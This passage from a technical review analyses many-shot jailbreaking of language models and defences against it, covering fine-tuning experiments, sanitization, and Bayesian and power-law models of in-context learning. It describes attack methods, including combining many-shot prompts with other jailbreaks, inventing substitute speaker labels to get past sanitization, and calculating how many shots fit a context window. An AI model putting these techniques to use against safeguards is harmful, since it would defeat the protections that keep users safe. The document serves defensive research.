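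They tried two combinations of MSJ with other jailbreaks. The first used a known technique that sets a model's helpfulness training against its safety training by making each answer appear to have already begun with agreement. This made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length. In the separate HarmBench experiments, combining MSJ with other jailbreaks raised its success rate from 31% to around 40%.

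The second combination, which added a 20-token string to each question, worked less well. An automated search had chosen the string to make compliance more likely. It had a large effect on a request without demonstrations but a much smaller one in longer prompts, perhaps because the effect depended on the string's position. The effect of a string that the search found using a 10-shot prompt depended little on the number of shots. An attacker needs only one jailbreak that combines well with MSJ, even though not all do.

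Suppose an attack needs 64 shots, the exponent is 0.05 and the floor is zero. Under the threshold formula, training that raises the NLL curve by 30% would increase the number of shots needed to about 12,000. At 340 tokens per shot, that is about 4 million tokens, too many for a million-token window. If the attacker then added a second jailbreak that lowered the curve by 10%, the attack would need about 1,500 shots, or 500,000 tokens, and would fit in the window again.

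Changing the labels in the prompt can also lower the intercept while leaving the slope about the same, so developers can't rely on watching for long runs of "user" and "assistant" labels. Anil and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations at the user label and at the assistant label across 1,000 ordinary conversations. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the activations at these words came to resemble those at the real labels, even when the conversation began with the assistant, which does not normally happen. The model inferred from the pattern alone which word stood for which speaker, so an attacker who has to avoid the standard labels can establish new ones within the prompt.

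The third reason for doubt is that larger models tend to have larger exponents, as Anil and colleagues found when they attacked Claude 2.0 models of five sizes. If the exponent in the hypothetical case rose from 0.05 to 0.06, the same 30% increase in the curve would multiply the number of shots by 79 instead of 190. A developer would have to keep raising the intercept as models grew to preserve the delay.

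This trend may not hold for every task. The formula with a single exponent for all model sizes failed on the psychopathy questionnaire but fit two question-answering datasets.

Delay is still useful, though these are good reasons not to rely on it alone. An attacker who needs thousands of demonstrations has to pay for a very long prompt and is easier to notice. A developer can also combine a higher intercept with other defenses. Anil and colleagues explicitly left open that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning could work better, but they expected it to be hard to do without damaging the model in other ways.

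### How far the results reach

All of these training experiments used Anthropic's own models from 2023, and the code, data and models are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly. The paper also gives no table of exponents and no error bars. In the checklist that NeurIPS requires, Anil and colleagues say they were describing trends, and that showing the same trend on several datasets was more valuable than measuring one dataset very precisely. That is reasonable for a first paper on the attack, but the claim that the exponent did not change is based largely on their reading of the curves, and they could have missed a small decrease.

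The missing numbers matter because a floor can make curves with different exponents look parallel. In the earlier example, the total NLL is 110, of which 90 is a floor set by the exact wording, and the exponent is 0.3. If training raises the total to 143 without changing the floor, and the line is as steep as before at that point, the exponent has fallen to about 0.15, because a larger share of the NLL is now above the floor. Anil and colleagues must have fitted the floor in some way, since they report that it did not shift. Without the fitted values, though, readers can't check whether the exponent fell while the slope stayed the same.

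For the models with targeted training, the paper reports only NLL, not attack success rates. In the announcement, Anil and colleagues write that harmful outputs "eventually appeared" after fine-tuning, but they do not say how many shots this took. The published results therefore do not show how much the training delayed harmful outputs in practice.

The training attacks were also short. Ten shots is far below the 64 or more at which Claude 2.0 began to comply with a substantial share of dangerous requests, and even the test prompts for supervised fine-tuning stopped at 30. The experiments are good evidence that training on short attacks does not remove the slope, but much weaker evidence about the effect of training on long ones. Ackerman and Panickssery later trained a model on attacks of up to 65 shots and found that its curve became substantially flatter.

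## A fine-tuning experiment that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery published their experiment in April 2025, a year after the attack became public. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 paper. The new experiment used an open model and far less training data than the 2024 runs, and unlike them, it changed the slope. On three of the four test sets, extra demonstrations no longer made harmful answers more likely, and the trained model gave proper answers to nearly all of the longest attacks. It is less clear whether this would hold in prompts much longer than the ones they tested.

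### The training data

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, making one pass through the data. Some examples were many-shot attacks that ended with a proper answer to the final request. The shortest had 8 shots, and the longest had 49 or 65. The rest were normal conversations and number-sequence tasks, which help keep a model from learning to refuse every long prompt.

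Half of the attacks in the training data used imitation role markers, which prepared the model for attackers who try to get around input sanitization. Sanitization strips user text of the special markers that separate user turns from assistant turns. An attacker can respond by inventing substitutes, such as arbitrary words that stand for the two speakers, and hoping that the model works out what they mean.

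The training loss covered only the real assistant's messages, so the model learned to imitate the proper answer at the end of each attack and not the harmful answers before it.

The new training run would have used only about 33 million tokens even if every example had filled the 8,192 tokens that Ackerman and Panickssery treated as the model's limit. That is 3% of the 1.07 billion tokens in the 2024 supervised fine-tuning run, so more training can't be why the new run did better.

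### How the curves changed

The tests used three sets of harmful requests and one set of innocent questions with insulting answers. Each cell in the table gives the intercept of the fitted line, then its slope. A negative slope means harmful answers become more likely as the attacker adds shots.

| Test set | Untrained | Untrained, sanitized | Trained | Trained, sanitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 1.07, −0.056 | 1.12, −0.046 | 1.25, −0.029 | 1.26, −0.033 |
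| Harmful 2 | 1.48, −0.032 | 1.51, −0.011 | 1.43, +0.036 | 1.63, +0.010 |
| Harmful 3 | 1.54, −0.036 | 1.54, −0.025 | 1.43, +0.006 | 1.51, +0.003 |
| Insults | 2.10, −0.057 | 2.31, −0.062 | 2.26, +0.003 | 2.32, +0.027 |

"Untrained" here means the model as Meta released it, which had already been through ordinary safety training. In the sanitized columns, the attacker had to use imitation markers.

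Training removed the downward slope on three sets and halved it on Harmful 1. The confidence interval for the trained model's slope there is −0.034 to −0.023, so the curve still clearly falls.

On Harmful 2 and Harmful 3, training also lowered the intercept slightly, the reverse of the 2024 pattern. With a single shot, the trained model was a little more likely than the original to give the reference harmful answer. The fitted lines cross at about 2 shots on Harmful 2 and about 6 on Harmful 3, and beyond that the trained model is safer. A tester who looked only at the intercept would have concluded that training made the model worse on both sets.

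The positive slopes are odd, because the formula C·n^(−α) + K cannot rise if C and α are positive. On Harmful 2, each additional bad example made the next bad answer less likely. The model may have learned to recognize the attack, in which case a longer prompt gives it more evidence of an attack. That would be a real defense, but it might depend on how closely an attack resembles the training examples. Combining the attack with a second jailbreak, as Anil and colleagues did, would be a good way to test this.

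The changes in NLL look small because Ackerman and Panickssery averaged over tokens. On Harmful 1, training raised the intercept by 0.18 per token. Over a hypothetical 100-token answer, the increase adds up to 18, which makes that exact answer about 66 million times less likely.

### What the model wrote

A change of style alone can raise NLL, so Ackerman and Panickssery also had the model write its own responses to attacks with 48 shots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 judged whether each response was appropriate. The table shows the share of appropriate responses, with a range where the judges disagreed.

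| Test set | Untrained | Untrained, sanitized | Trained | Trained, sanitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful 3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

The clearest improvement was for insults, where the share of appropriate responses rose from almost none to almost all. The 2024 paper has no comparable figures for its specially trained models, so this result is better evidence that training against the attack can change what a model does.

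The confidence intervals imply about 100 responses per cell, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. If the attack worked at random on 1% of attempts, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

On the three sets of harmful requests, sanitization alone did as well as training, although the curves were still falling. On Harmful 1 the slope went only from −0.056 to −0.046, but 99% of responses were appropriate at 48 shots. We can't tell from these success rates whether a curve has stopped falling or just hasn't fallen far enough yet to cause many failures. The difference in slopes suggests that, as prompts get longer, sanitization would fail sooner than training.

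On insults, sanitization raised the intercept by 10% but did not flatten the slope. It helped somewhat at 48 shots, though the judges disagreed widely about how much. It made no clear difference at 4 shots, where 49% to 60% of responses were appropriate with sanitization and 58% were appropriate without it.

Imitation markers seem to have confused this model, but Anil and colleagues had found that unusual labels appeared to make the attack more effective on a larger one. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that an 8-billion-parameter model is sometimes too weak to infer what the new markers mean. This fits the earlier finding that one of Anthropic's models came to treat unrelated words as speaker labels after a few exchanges. If their explanation is right, sanitization will protect more capable models less, and training will matter more.

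Combining the two defenses gave the highest overall NLL values, significantly above those for training alone on every set except Harmful 1, but it did not improve the slopes more than training alone did. Training has the advantage of also working for open models, which people can run on their own machines without sanitizing anything. But they can undo the training with further fine-tuning, as Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge.

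### What the training cost

To check that the training had not damaged in-context learning in general, Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "evens" and "odds". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to infer the rule from 1 to 64 examples. The trained model did essentially as well as the original.

That result is encouraging because it shows that training can preserve one kind of in-context learning while suppressing another. But the task is close to the number-sequence tasks in the training data, so the result doesn't show that the model would be equally good at learning, say, an unfamiliar writing style from 50 sample letters.

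Ackerman and Panickssery also tested the model on 400 requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures needless refusals. Half of the requests were harmful and half only sounded harmful. The trained model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and at least as many of the harmful ones. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, it scored 7.73 out of 10 against 7.85 for the original, a difference that was not statistically significant.

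Fine-tuning worsened the model's responses in long, ordinary conversations. Judges who saw a response from each model side by side preferred the original model's, as the table shows. The remaining comparisons were ties or had no consistent winner.

| Conversation | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Series of unrelated harmless questions | 20–23% | 52–59% |
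| Real user conversations from Chatbot Arena | 18–22% | 53% |
| Harmful requests after a series of refusals, set 1 | 48–52% | 29–36% |
| Harmful requests after a series of refusals, set 2 | 67–70% | 11–15% |

Ackerman and Panickssery read the responses and thought the trained model had lost some of the explanatory style and fondness for lists that the original had picked up in Meta's training. They also thought its refusals had become more specific to the request and less curt. When the judges rated responses one at a time, there was no significant difference in how appropriate the two models' responses were.

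This drawback is modest, and a developer could probably avoid it by mixing the attack examples into a much larger set of ordinary conversations, as Ackerman and Panickssery recommend. They also advise more testing before anyone uses the method in a leading commercial model.

### The methods they gave up on

One variant flattened the curves very effectively. Ackerman and Panickssery extended the training loss to the fake assistant's messages, so that the model also learned to predict the harmful answers inside the attack. They hoped this would help the model better distinguish the fake assistant from the real one. Although the responses looked fine in their tests, they judged the method too dangerous to pursue because the model might be learning the bad behavior itself.

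Their caution seems right, because training on harmful answers could flatten the harmful curve just as training on harmless answers flattened the harmless one in 2024. The flatter slope would then look like the result of a good defense, even though the model had only become better at predicting harmful text.

They also tried to label the speakers inside the model so that an attacker could not disguise one as the other. They added one fixed pattern of numbers to the activations at each token of user text and a different pattern at each token of assistant text. Without further training, the patterns were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they also disrupted harmless examples. Teaching the model to use them during fine-tuning did not help reliably. Preliminary exercises taught the model to pick out text by its label perfectly, but this had no effect on its response to many-shot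 attacks.

### Why the result differs from 2024

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the examples with imitation markers, writing that without them the trained model does not generalize beyond its training set. A model that has seen only one format could learn to refuse only in that format, while varied markers might lead it to learn a broader rule, such as ignoring how any earlier "assistant" behaved.

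This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the 2024 failure very well. Anil and colleagues tested standard attacks of the kind they had trained on, and the slope did not improve even between 1 and 10 shots, the lengths in the training data. A failure to generalize doesn't readily explain why the defense didn't work on familiar attacks. The markers could still have helped indirectly if they made the training task harder to solve with a superficial rule.

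The length of the training attacks seems at least as important. The 2024 runs trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. The 2025 run trained on up to 65 and tested on 48, so none of its tests went beyond the trained range. Testing beyond that range can't fully explain the difference, because the 2024 curve kept falling inside the trained range too. But longer attacks also give the training more to correct. At 48 shots, the original Llama model responded badly to between 21% and 46% of the harmful requests, depending on the set, and to nearly all of the insult prompts. Short attacks rarely worked on Claude 2.0 except for insults, which this explanation therefore does not cover.

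The choice of model may have mattered, though not because Llama's curve was easier to flatten. Its slope on insults was −0.057 before training, and the corresponding slope in the 2024 runs was probably no steeper than about −0.07. A larger model might respond differently, perhaps by learning to distinguish the training attacks from slightly different ones, but nobody seems to have published a replication on one.

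Averaging NLL over tokens, instead of summing it as Anil and colleagues did, is unlikely to explain the difference. For a single answer, averaging divides every NLL on the curve by the same number, which moves the line down on logarithmic axes without tilting it. Summing gives long answers more weight, so averages over many answers can shift a little, but that could hardly turn a falling curve into a rising one.

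A straight-line fit also can't show whether training lowered the exponent or raised the floor, though either would be a real fix. More worryingly, training may have done neither and only raised n_c in the bounded power law, which would postpone the fall. A model trained on attacks of up to 65 shots could plausibly have a curve that stays flat for about that many shots, and tests that stop at 48 would not reach the end of the flat stretch.

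To separate these explanations, someone could train four copies of the same model, on short or long attacks with or without imitation markers, and test each copy on attacks much longer than any in training. If the copy trained on long attacks with ordinary markers had a flat curve, the length of the training attacks would explain the flattening.

### The projection to 256 shots

The projection that the attack would start to work at about 256 shots is for Harmful 1, the only set where the trained model's curve still falls. Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolated because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. However, Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) lists 128K tokens for the 8B and 70B models, and the specifications reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* give the same figure for the 8B version. The projected attack would take about 32,000 tokens, a quarter of that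 window, so with enough computer memory the researchers could have run it instead of extrapolating.

The projection also depends on what the slope means. The paper presents it as reflecting the exponent of the power law. If the exponent is 0.029 and the curve starts at 1.25, the NLL reaches 1.0 at 1.25^(1/0.029) shots, which is about 2,200. The result is near 256 only if the slope is the amount the NLL falls each time the number of shots doubles. At 0.029 per doubling, a fall of 0.25 takes 8.6 doublings, or about 390 shots. This looks like the calculation behind the published figure.

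The threshold of 1.0 is also doubtful. Ackerman and Panickssery chose it partly because the original model responded appropriately to only about 94% of the Harmful 1 attacks with 4 shots, which they took as the point where jailbreaks begin. But the same model scored 92% to 95% with no demonstrations, so those failures probably had nothing to do with the attack. With sanitization, its NLL at 48 shots was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how one reads the slope, and 99% of its responses were still appropriate. A threshold of 0.9 may be closer to the point where jailbreaks begin.

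The table shows how much these two choices matter. At the paper's rate of about 125 tokens per shot, the model's real context window holds roughly 1,000 shots.

| Meaning of the slope | Shots needed, threshold 1.0 | Shots needed, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in NLL per doubling | 390 | 4,300 |
| Exponent of a power law | 2,200 | 83,000 |

Only the first of these four attacks would fit. The uncertainty in the slope widens the range further. With a threshold of 1.0 and a fixed fall per doubling, the confidence interval alone gives a range of about 160 to 1,900 shots.

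We also can't apply a threshold from one set to another. The original model insulted people in nearly every response at an NLL of about 1.7 or 1.8, well above the level at which it still handled Harmful 1 properly. So the projection is a poor guide to when the trained model would fail. The trained model might also never fail on the other three sets, since their curves don't slope downward.

### Whether training on short attacks protects against long ones

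Ackerman and Panickssery expected that if the curve started to fall in longer prompts, training on longer attacks might fix it. This becomes expensive with a million-token window, because the training examples would have to be nearly that long. A defense that developers could train on short attacks and rely on against long ones would be far more practical.

Research on adversarial suffixes offers some evidence for this. These suffixes are strings found by automated search, and Anil and colleagues also combined them with many-shot jailbreaking. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can be defended against suffixes of length M by training it on suffixes whose length grows only as the square root of M. They trained five open models and found that attack success rose with the ratio of √M to the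 training length. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment.

Fu and colleagues' theory is closer to many-shot jailbreaking than their experiments are. They study a simplified model that learns a numerical rule from examples in its prompt, some of which an attacker has altered. They prove a limit on the trained model's error that depends on √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the numbers of altered examples in testing and training.

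If shots followed the same rule exactly, training on 65 shots would protect as well at about 4,200 shots as training on 10 would at 100. Training examples with 54 shots would then be enough to cover a million-token window, which holds about 2,900 shots of 340 tokens each.

There are good reasons not to count on this. In the theory, the attacker alters only some of the examples in the prompt, changes their inputs by a limited amount, and leaves their answers correct. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes every answer, and those answers make the attack work. The limit also gets weaker as the attack gets longer, so even in theory, training at a fixed length would only delay a sufficiently long attack. In the 2024 experiments, 10-shot training failed to flatten the curve even at 30 shots, well short of 100.

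Very long prompts may also weaken a model for reasons that have little to do with harmful demonstrations. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran many-shot attacks of up to 128,000 tokens and varied their topic, format, instructions and number of shots per token. They found that prompt length mattered most. Repeating the same shots or filling the prompt with random text could get past a model's safety training.

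Training the model to disregard bad examples might not help against random text, which contains no bad examples to copy. A flat curve at 48 shots, in prompts of roughly 6,000 tokens, is weak evidence about prompts 20 times as long. A longer test of the trained Llama model should include prompts of harmless filler of the same length. Without them, a rise in harmful answers at 1,000 shots could mean either that the model had started to learn from the demonstrations again or that it had become less reliable in a very long prompt.

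## Statistical models of why training changes the starting point and not the learning

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, training made harmful answers less likely at the start of a prompt but left each demonstration about as useful to the attacker as before. Several statistical models of in-context learning predict this. Their predictions differ on how far training can delay the attack and on what kind of training could stop it altogether.

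### Demonstrations as evidence

In the Bayesian account, the model uses its prompt as evidence about what kind of conversation it is continuing. Suppose there are only two kinds, one in which the assistant complies with harmful requests and one in which it refuses. The prior is the probability the model gives each kind before any demonstrations. A compliant answer is more likely in the first kind, so each demonstration of compliance raises that kind's probability. After enough demonstrations, this probability is close to one, and the model continues the conversation by complying.

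The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. The odds are the probability of a compliant assistant divided by the probability of a refusing one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If every shot is equally strong evidence, Bayes' theorem gives:

log-odds after n shots = prior log-odds + n × evidence per shot

Suppose the prior probability of a compliant assistant is 1 in 1,000, a log-odds of −6.9, and each shot adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The odds reach 50-50 after 14 shots. If safety training cuts the prior odds a hundredfold, the log-odds fall by 4.6, and the attacker needs about nine more shots to reach 50-50. Another hundredfold cut adds another nine. To keep the odds from reaching 50-50 until 1,000 shots, training would have to lower the prior odds to about one in 10^217.

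The delay adds to the number of shots needed, whereas a higher intercept in the power law multiplies it. The table compares the two by the number of shots needed to bring the probability of a one-word answer to 50%. The power law has an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, and its NLL at one shot is the starting NLL.

| Starting probability | Starting NLL | Shots needed, constant evidence | Shots needed, power law |
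|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 14 | 99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 23 | 276 |
| 1 in 10 million | 16.1 | 32 | 541 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20.7 | 41 | 894 |

Each hundredfold cut adds nine shots in the third column, but 177, then 265, then 353 in the last. A developer who trusts the power law might reasonably think raising the intercept is worthwhile. With constant evidence of this strength it hardly is, since the nine extra shots take up only about 3,000 tokens. But the result depends on how strong the evidence is. If the same attack had originally needed 128 shots, each shot would be worth only 0.054, and a hundredfold cut would add about 85 shots.

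Training might change only the prior because ordinary safety data consists of conversations in which the assistant behaves well. Training on these conversations teaches the model that bad assistants are rare, but teaches it little about what happens next after an assistant has behaved badly fifty times in a conversation.

### A law with separate numbers for prior and knowledge

Arora and colleagues turned this account into a formula that they could fit to measured curves. For a model choosing between a demonstrated behavior (+) and everything else (−), the probability of the next demonstrated answer after n shots is:

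P(n) = (ρ₊·P₊^(En+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(En+1)) / (ρ₊·P₊^(En) + ρ₋·P₋^(En))

The priors are ρ₊ and ρ₋. P₊ is the probability of the demonstrated answer if the model is certain that the demonstrated behavior applies, and P₋ is the probability of that answer under everything else. E (K in the paper) is the efficiency of in-context learning. It lets one demonstration count as more or less than one Bayesian update, since real demonstrations are many tokens long and some are more informative than others.

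With no shots, P(n) is the average of P₊ and P₋ weighted by the priors. Each shot adds E·ln(P₊/P₋) to the log-odds. As n grows, P(n) approaches P₊, so the NLL cannot fall below −ln P₊. The law therefore separates three things a defense might change, as in this hypothetical case with ρ₊ = 0.001, P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.0001 and E = 0.055.

| Change | Evidence per shot | Shots to reach even odds | Eventual probability of the harmful answer |
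|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 14 | 90% |
| Prior odds cut a hundredfold | 0.5 | 23 | 90% |
| Efficiency cut to a tenth | 0.05 | 138 | 90% |
| P₊ cut to 0.001 | 0.13 | 55 | 0.1% |

Only the last change protects the model at every prompt length. With that change, the model would rarely give a harmful answer even after inferring with certainty that the conversation calls for one, perhaps because it has lost the relevant knowledge.

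The derivation assumes that all the demonstrations are identical, which is never true in real attacks. The efficiency coefficient can absorb some of the mismatch, but that makes the coefficient harder to interpret.

### Training small models on one source out of five

Arora and colleagues tested which of these numbers training changes by building small models whose knowledge they controlled. They generated text from five artificial sources, each a hidden Markov model, which produces symbols while moving at random between hidden states. They trained models with up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters on an equal mix of all five, then gave them prompts containing examples from a single source and measured how quickly they learned from the examples. Models with fewer than three layers did not learn from the examples at all.

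The fitted values made sense before any further training. The priors were roughly equal, matching the mix, and longer examples gave a higher efficiency.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on one favored source, as a rough analogue of safety training, and tested whether examples in the prompt could bring back the other four. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning moved the prior strongly toward the favored source but left the models' knowledge of the others largely intact. Past a certain amount of training, the prior shifted abruptly and almost completely. Heavier training also lowered the probabilities the models gave to the other sources' correct symbols, so they were losing their knowledge of those sources.

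Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted, but damage to knowledge began after about the same number of examples in models of every size. An earlier version of the experiment had suggested that size also affected when this damage began, but its smaller models had not finished learning the original mix.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) changed more than the prior. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Here the preferred text came from the favored source and the rejected text from one of the others. The training altered the model's knowledge of all five sources and even lowered the probabilities of correct symbols from the favored one. This is a known problem with DPO. Its objective depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so both can fall as long as the rejected answer's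 probability falls further.

These results suggest that enough training can remove a behavior and not just make it rarer. But the heaviest fine-tuning used as much data as five passes through the original training set, far more than real safety training uses relative to pretraining. It also did nothing to preserve the other sources. A developer training a real model has to be more careful, because much of the knowledge behind a harmful answer is useful for other tasks.

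The fits also get worse as training gets heavier. For the Bayesian law, the average error rose from about 3% of the mean probability after the lightest supervised fine-tuning to 11% after the heaviest. The claim that light training mostly moves the prior therefore rests on better fits than the claim about lost knowledge.

### Llama before and after safety training

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has only learned to predict text, with the Instruct version, which has also been through instruction and safety training. The tests included three personality questionnaires and a jailbreaking set made from HarmBench requests. For the jailbreaking set, they measured the probability of a fixed compliant opening phrase rather than that of a whole answer.

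Instruct had a lower prior than Base for all four unsafe behaviors. But with enough demonstrations, the probability it gave to the unsafe behavior approached certainty in the fit, as it did in Base. The paper concludes that instruction tuning only changes the prior, possibly because it uses so much less computing power than pretraining.

The word "merely" is too strong, because the paper's appendix shows that the other fitted numbers also change. Ranges in the table cover both the answers that match the trait and those that oppose it.

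| Test | Efficiency, Base | Efficiency, Instruct | P₊, Base | P₊, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

On the questionnaires, efficiency fell by more than half, which is hard to describe as a change in the prior alone. The drop doesn't prove that demonstrations became weaker evidence, because the evidence per shot also depends on P₊ and P₋. P₊ rose to almost 1, so once the demonstrations have had their full effect, Instruct gives the malign answer more reliably than Base does. This may be because Base is worse at following a question-and-answer format, and its performance also got worse in longer prompts.

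For HarmBench, P₊ fell from 0.85 to 0.39, which would raise the floor of the NLL from 0.17 to 0.94. The drop could be a real safety gain, or Instruct may just open its harmful answers with a different phrase.

### How well the Bayesian law fits

The other laws fit about as well. The logistic law in the table is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of the number of shots. Errors are percentages of the mean probability. The last column averages seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

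| Law | Small models after supervised fine-tuning | Small models after DPO | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 7.0% | 8.5% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power | 6.9% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 6.8% | 8.3% | 16.0% |
| Bayesian | 7.0% | 8.5% | 16.3% |

Most of the differences in the last column are not statistically significant. The Bayesian law is the most accurate at forecasting the small models' curves from their first 5%, but not from their first 10%. With 10%, its error averaged over the five model sizes is 4.4%, against 4.2% for the plain power law.

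The law's error also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Bayesian law's error was 1% to 3% on the questionnaires but 19% on the HarmBench set. For one of the Gemma models, the HarmBench error exceeded 100%. So the law describes yes-or-no answers well but does rather poorly on harmful requests, which are the main concern.

Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove that language models are Bayesian learners. A good fit can't establish that training changed the prior if other laws, which have no prior, fit equally well.

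### Changing the prior from inside the model

A more direct test of the account is to change the supposed prior and see whether the curve moves as predicted. Bigelow and colleagues did this with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. They made the pattern for each personality trait by subtracting the average activations for one set of answers from those for the opposite set. They added it at a single layer, varying its strength to push the model toward the trait or away from it.

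Their formula for the log-odds of the trait is:

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·n^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, a converts it into log-odds, b is the prior log-odds without steering, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The last term grows more slowly than n when α is between 0 and 1, because later demonstrations count for less. Bigelow and colleagues introduced this discount to match the power laws measured in earlier work. A strict Bayesian learner facing equally informative examples would have α = 0.

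The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five personality traits, at 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 shots. Steering shifted the learning curves sideways, so the model needed fewer demonstrations when steered toward a trait and more when steered away from it. The researchers fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α, then predicted the model's behavior at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average. Results were about as good for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, and for a task in which the models had to learn scrambled sentiment labels. The 70B model adopted the traits after only a few examples.

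This is good evidence that the effects of a constant push and a series of demonstrations add up in log-odds. It is weaker evidence about how long an attack must be, because the held-out data covered new steering strengths but not longer prompts. Many of the measured probabilities are also near 100%, where the curve has flattened and is easy to predict.

The formula gives the number of shots at which the trait becomes more likely than not:

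shots needed = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0, this reduces to the additive delay, where each hundredfold cut in the prior odds adds the same number of shots to the attack. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, an attack against prior odds of 1 in 1,000 needs 48 shots. One hundredfold cut raises this to 133, an increase of 85, and a second raises it to 260, an increase of 127. The discount makes the delay more like the one in the power law, so a developer would need to know α to judge how much a lower prior helps.

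Steering away from harmful behavior would also only delay a jailbreak, since it leaves the evidence term unchanged. A developer can't keep increasing the steering strength either, because at large strengths the effect broke down and the models' answers drifted toward 50/50, even after many demonstrations.

The derivation assumes that the NLL falls as a power law, which is inconsistent with the formula it produces. Under that formula, once the trait is likely, the NLL of a yes-or-no answer is approximately e^(−log-odds), which falls faster than any power law as shots accumulate. The discount is therefore better understood as a useful correction than as a consequence of Bayesian reasoning.

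The experiment also tested steering, not safety training. If training changes only the prior, it should shift the log-odds by the same amount at every shot count. Measuring one model on the same prompts before and after training would test this.

### What attention heads could do

Anil and colleagues looked for an explanation in the structure of the models by studying simplified induction heads, components that search the prompt for earlier occurrences of the current pattern and copy what came next. They proposed two mechanisms by which such heads could produce power laws, with exponents of 1 and 1/2, and left it to later research to test whether real models use them.

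An attention head could produce these exponents because it divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier parts of the prompt. Suppose each harmful demonstration gets one unit of weight and everything that favors a refusal gets c units in total. After n demonstrations, their share of the attention is n/(n + c). If this share is the probability of the harmful answer, the answer's NLL is ln(1 + c/n), which is close to c/n once n is much larger than c. Ten times as many demonstrations then give a tenth of the NLL, so the exponent is 1.

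An exponent of 1/2 can come from averaging. If each demonstration gives a noisy signal of what the answer should look like, an attention head that averages n of them has a typical error proportional to 1/√n. If the NLL above its floor is proportional to this error, halving that excess NLL takes four times as many demonstrations.

In both cases the exponent comes from how the head combines examples, not from what they contain. Safety training could increase c, the weight on refusal, and the attacker would then need proportionally more shots. To change the exponent, training would have to change how the head combines examples, and harmless tasks may depend on the same head. This would explain why a billion tokens of training against the attack did not change the exponent.

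But the two exponents match few of the measured curves. For long answers, the measured slopes were below about 0.1, though a large floor may make steeper slopes look shallower. For Claude 2.0's answers to the questionnaires, the plotted NLL spans about four orders of magnitude between the shortest prompts and 128 shots, so some of those slopes were probably steeper than 1. Fixed exponents also can't explain why larger models learned faster from demonstrations. And Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that training can flatten the harmful curve while preserving at least one harmless kind of in-context learning.

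Arora and colleagues object that the mechanisms predict a plain power law, while curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. They conclude that the toy model can't be the real mechanism. The differences in fit are small, so this gives reason to doubt the toy model but hardly refutes it.

### A proof that long enough prompts succeed

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a more general result a year before many-shot jailbreaking became public. It says that if a model contains a badly behaved component with any probability above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave like that component. The proof treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

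P = w·P_bad + (1 − w)·P_good

The weight w is the prior of the bad component. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good. The theorem also assumes that the bad component's average score stays below a fixed negative number for every prompt, and that the two components remain distinguishable. This means that in text generated by the bad component, each new sentence raises the log-odds of that component by more than β on average, however long the text already is.

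The attacker's prompt is text of the kind the bad component would write. After enough sentences, such text is so much likelier under the bad component that its posterior weight approaches 1, even if w was tiny. Wolf and colleagues show that the model's average score comes within ε of the bad component's limit after at most this many sentences:

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

The delay is again additive, because the length grows with the logarithm of 1/w. For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, they estimated ln(1/w) at 18 to 30, a prior of between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20 per sentence. With the lowest prior, the lowest β and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a length of about seven sentences. Making the prior a hundred times smaller would add less than one sentence.

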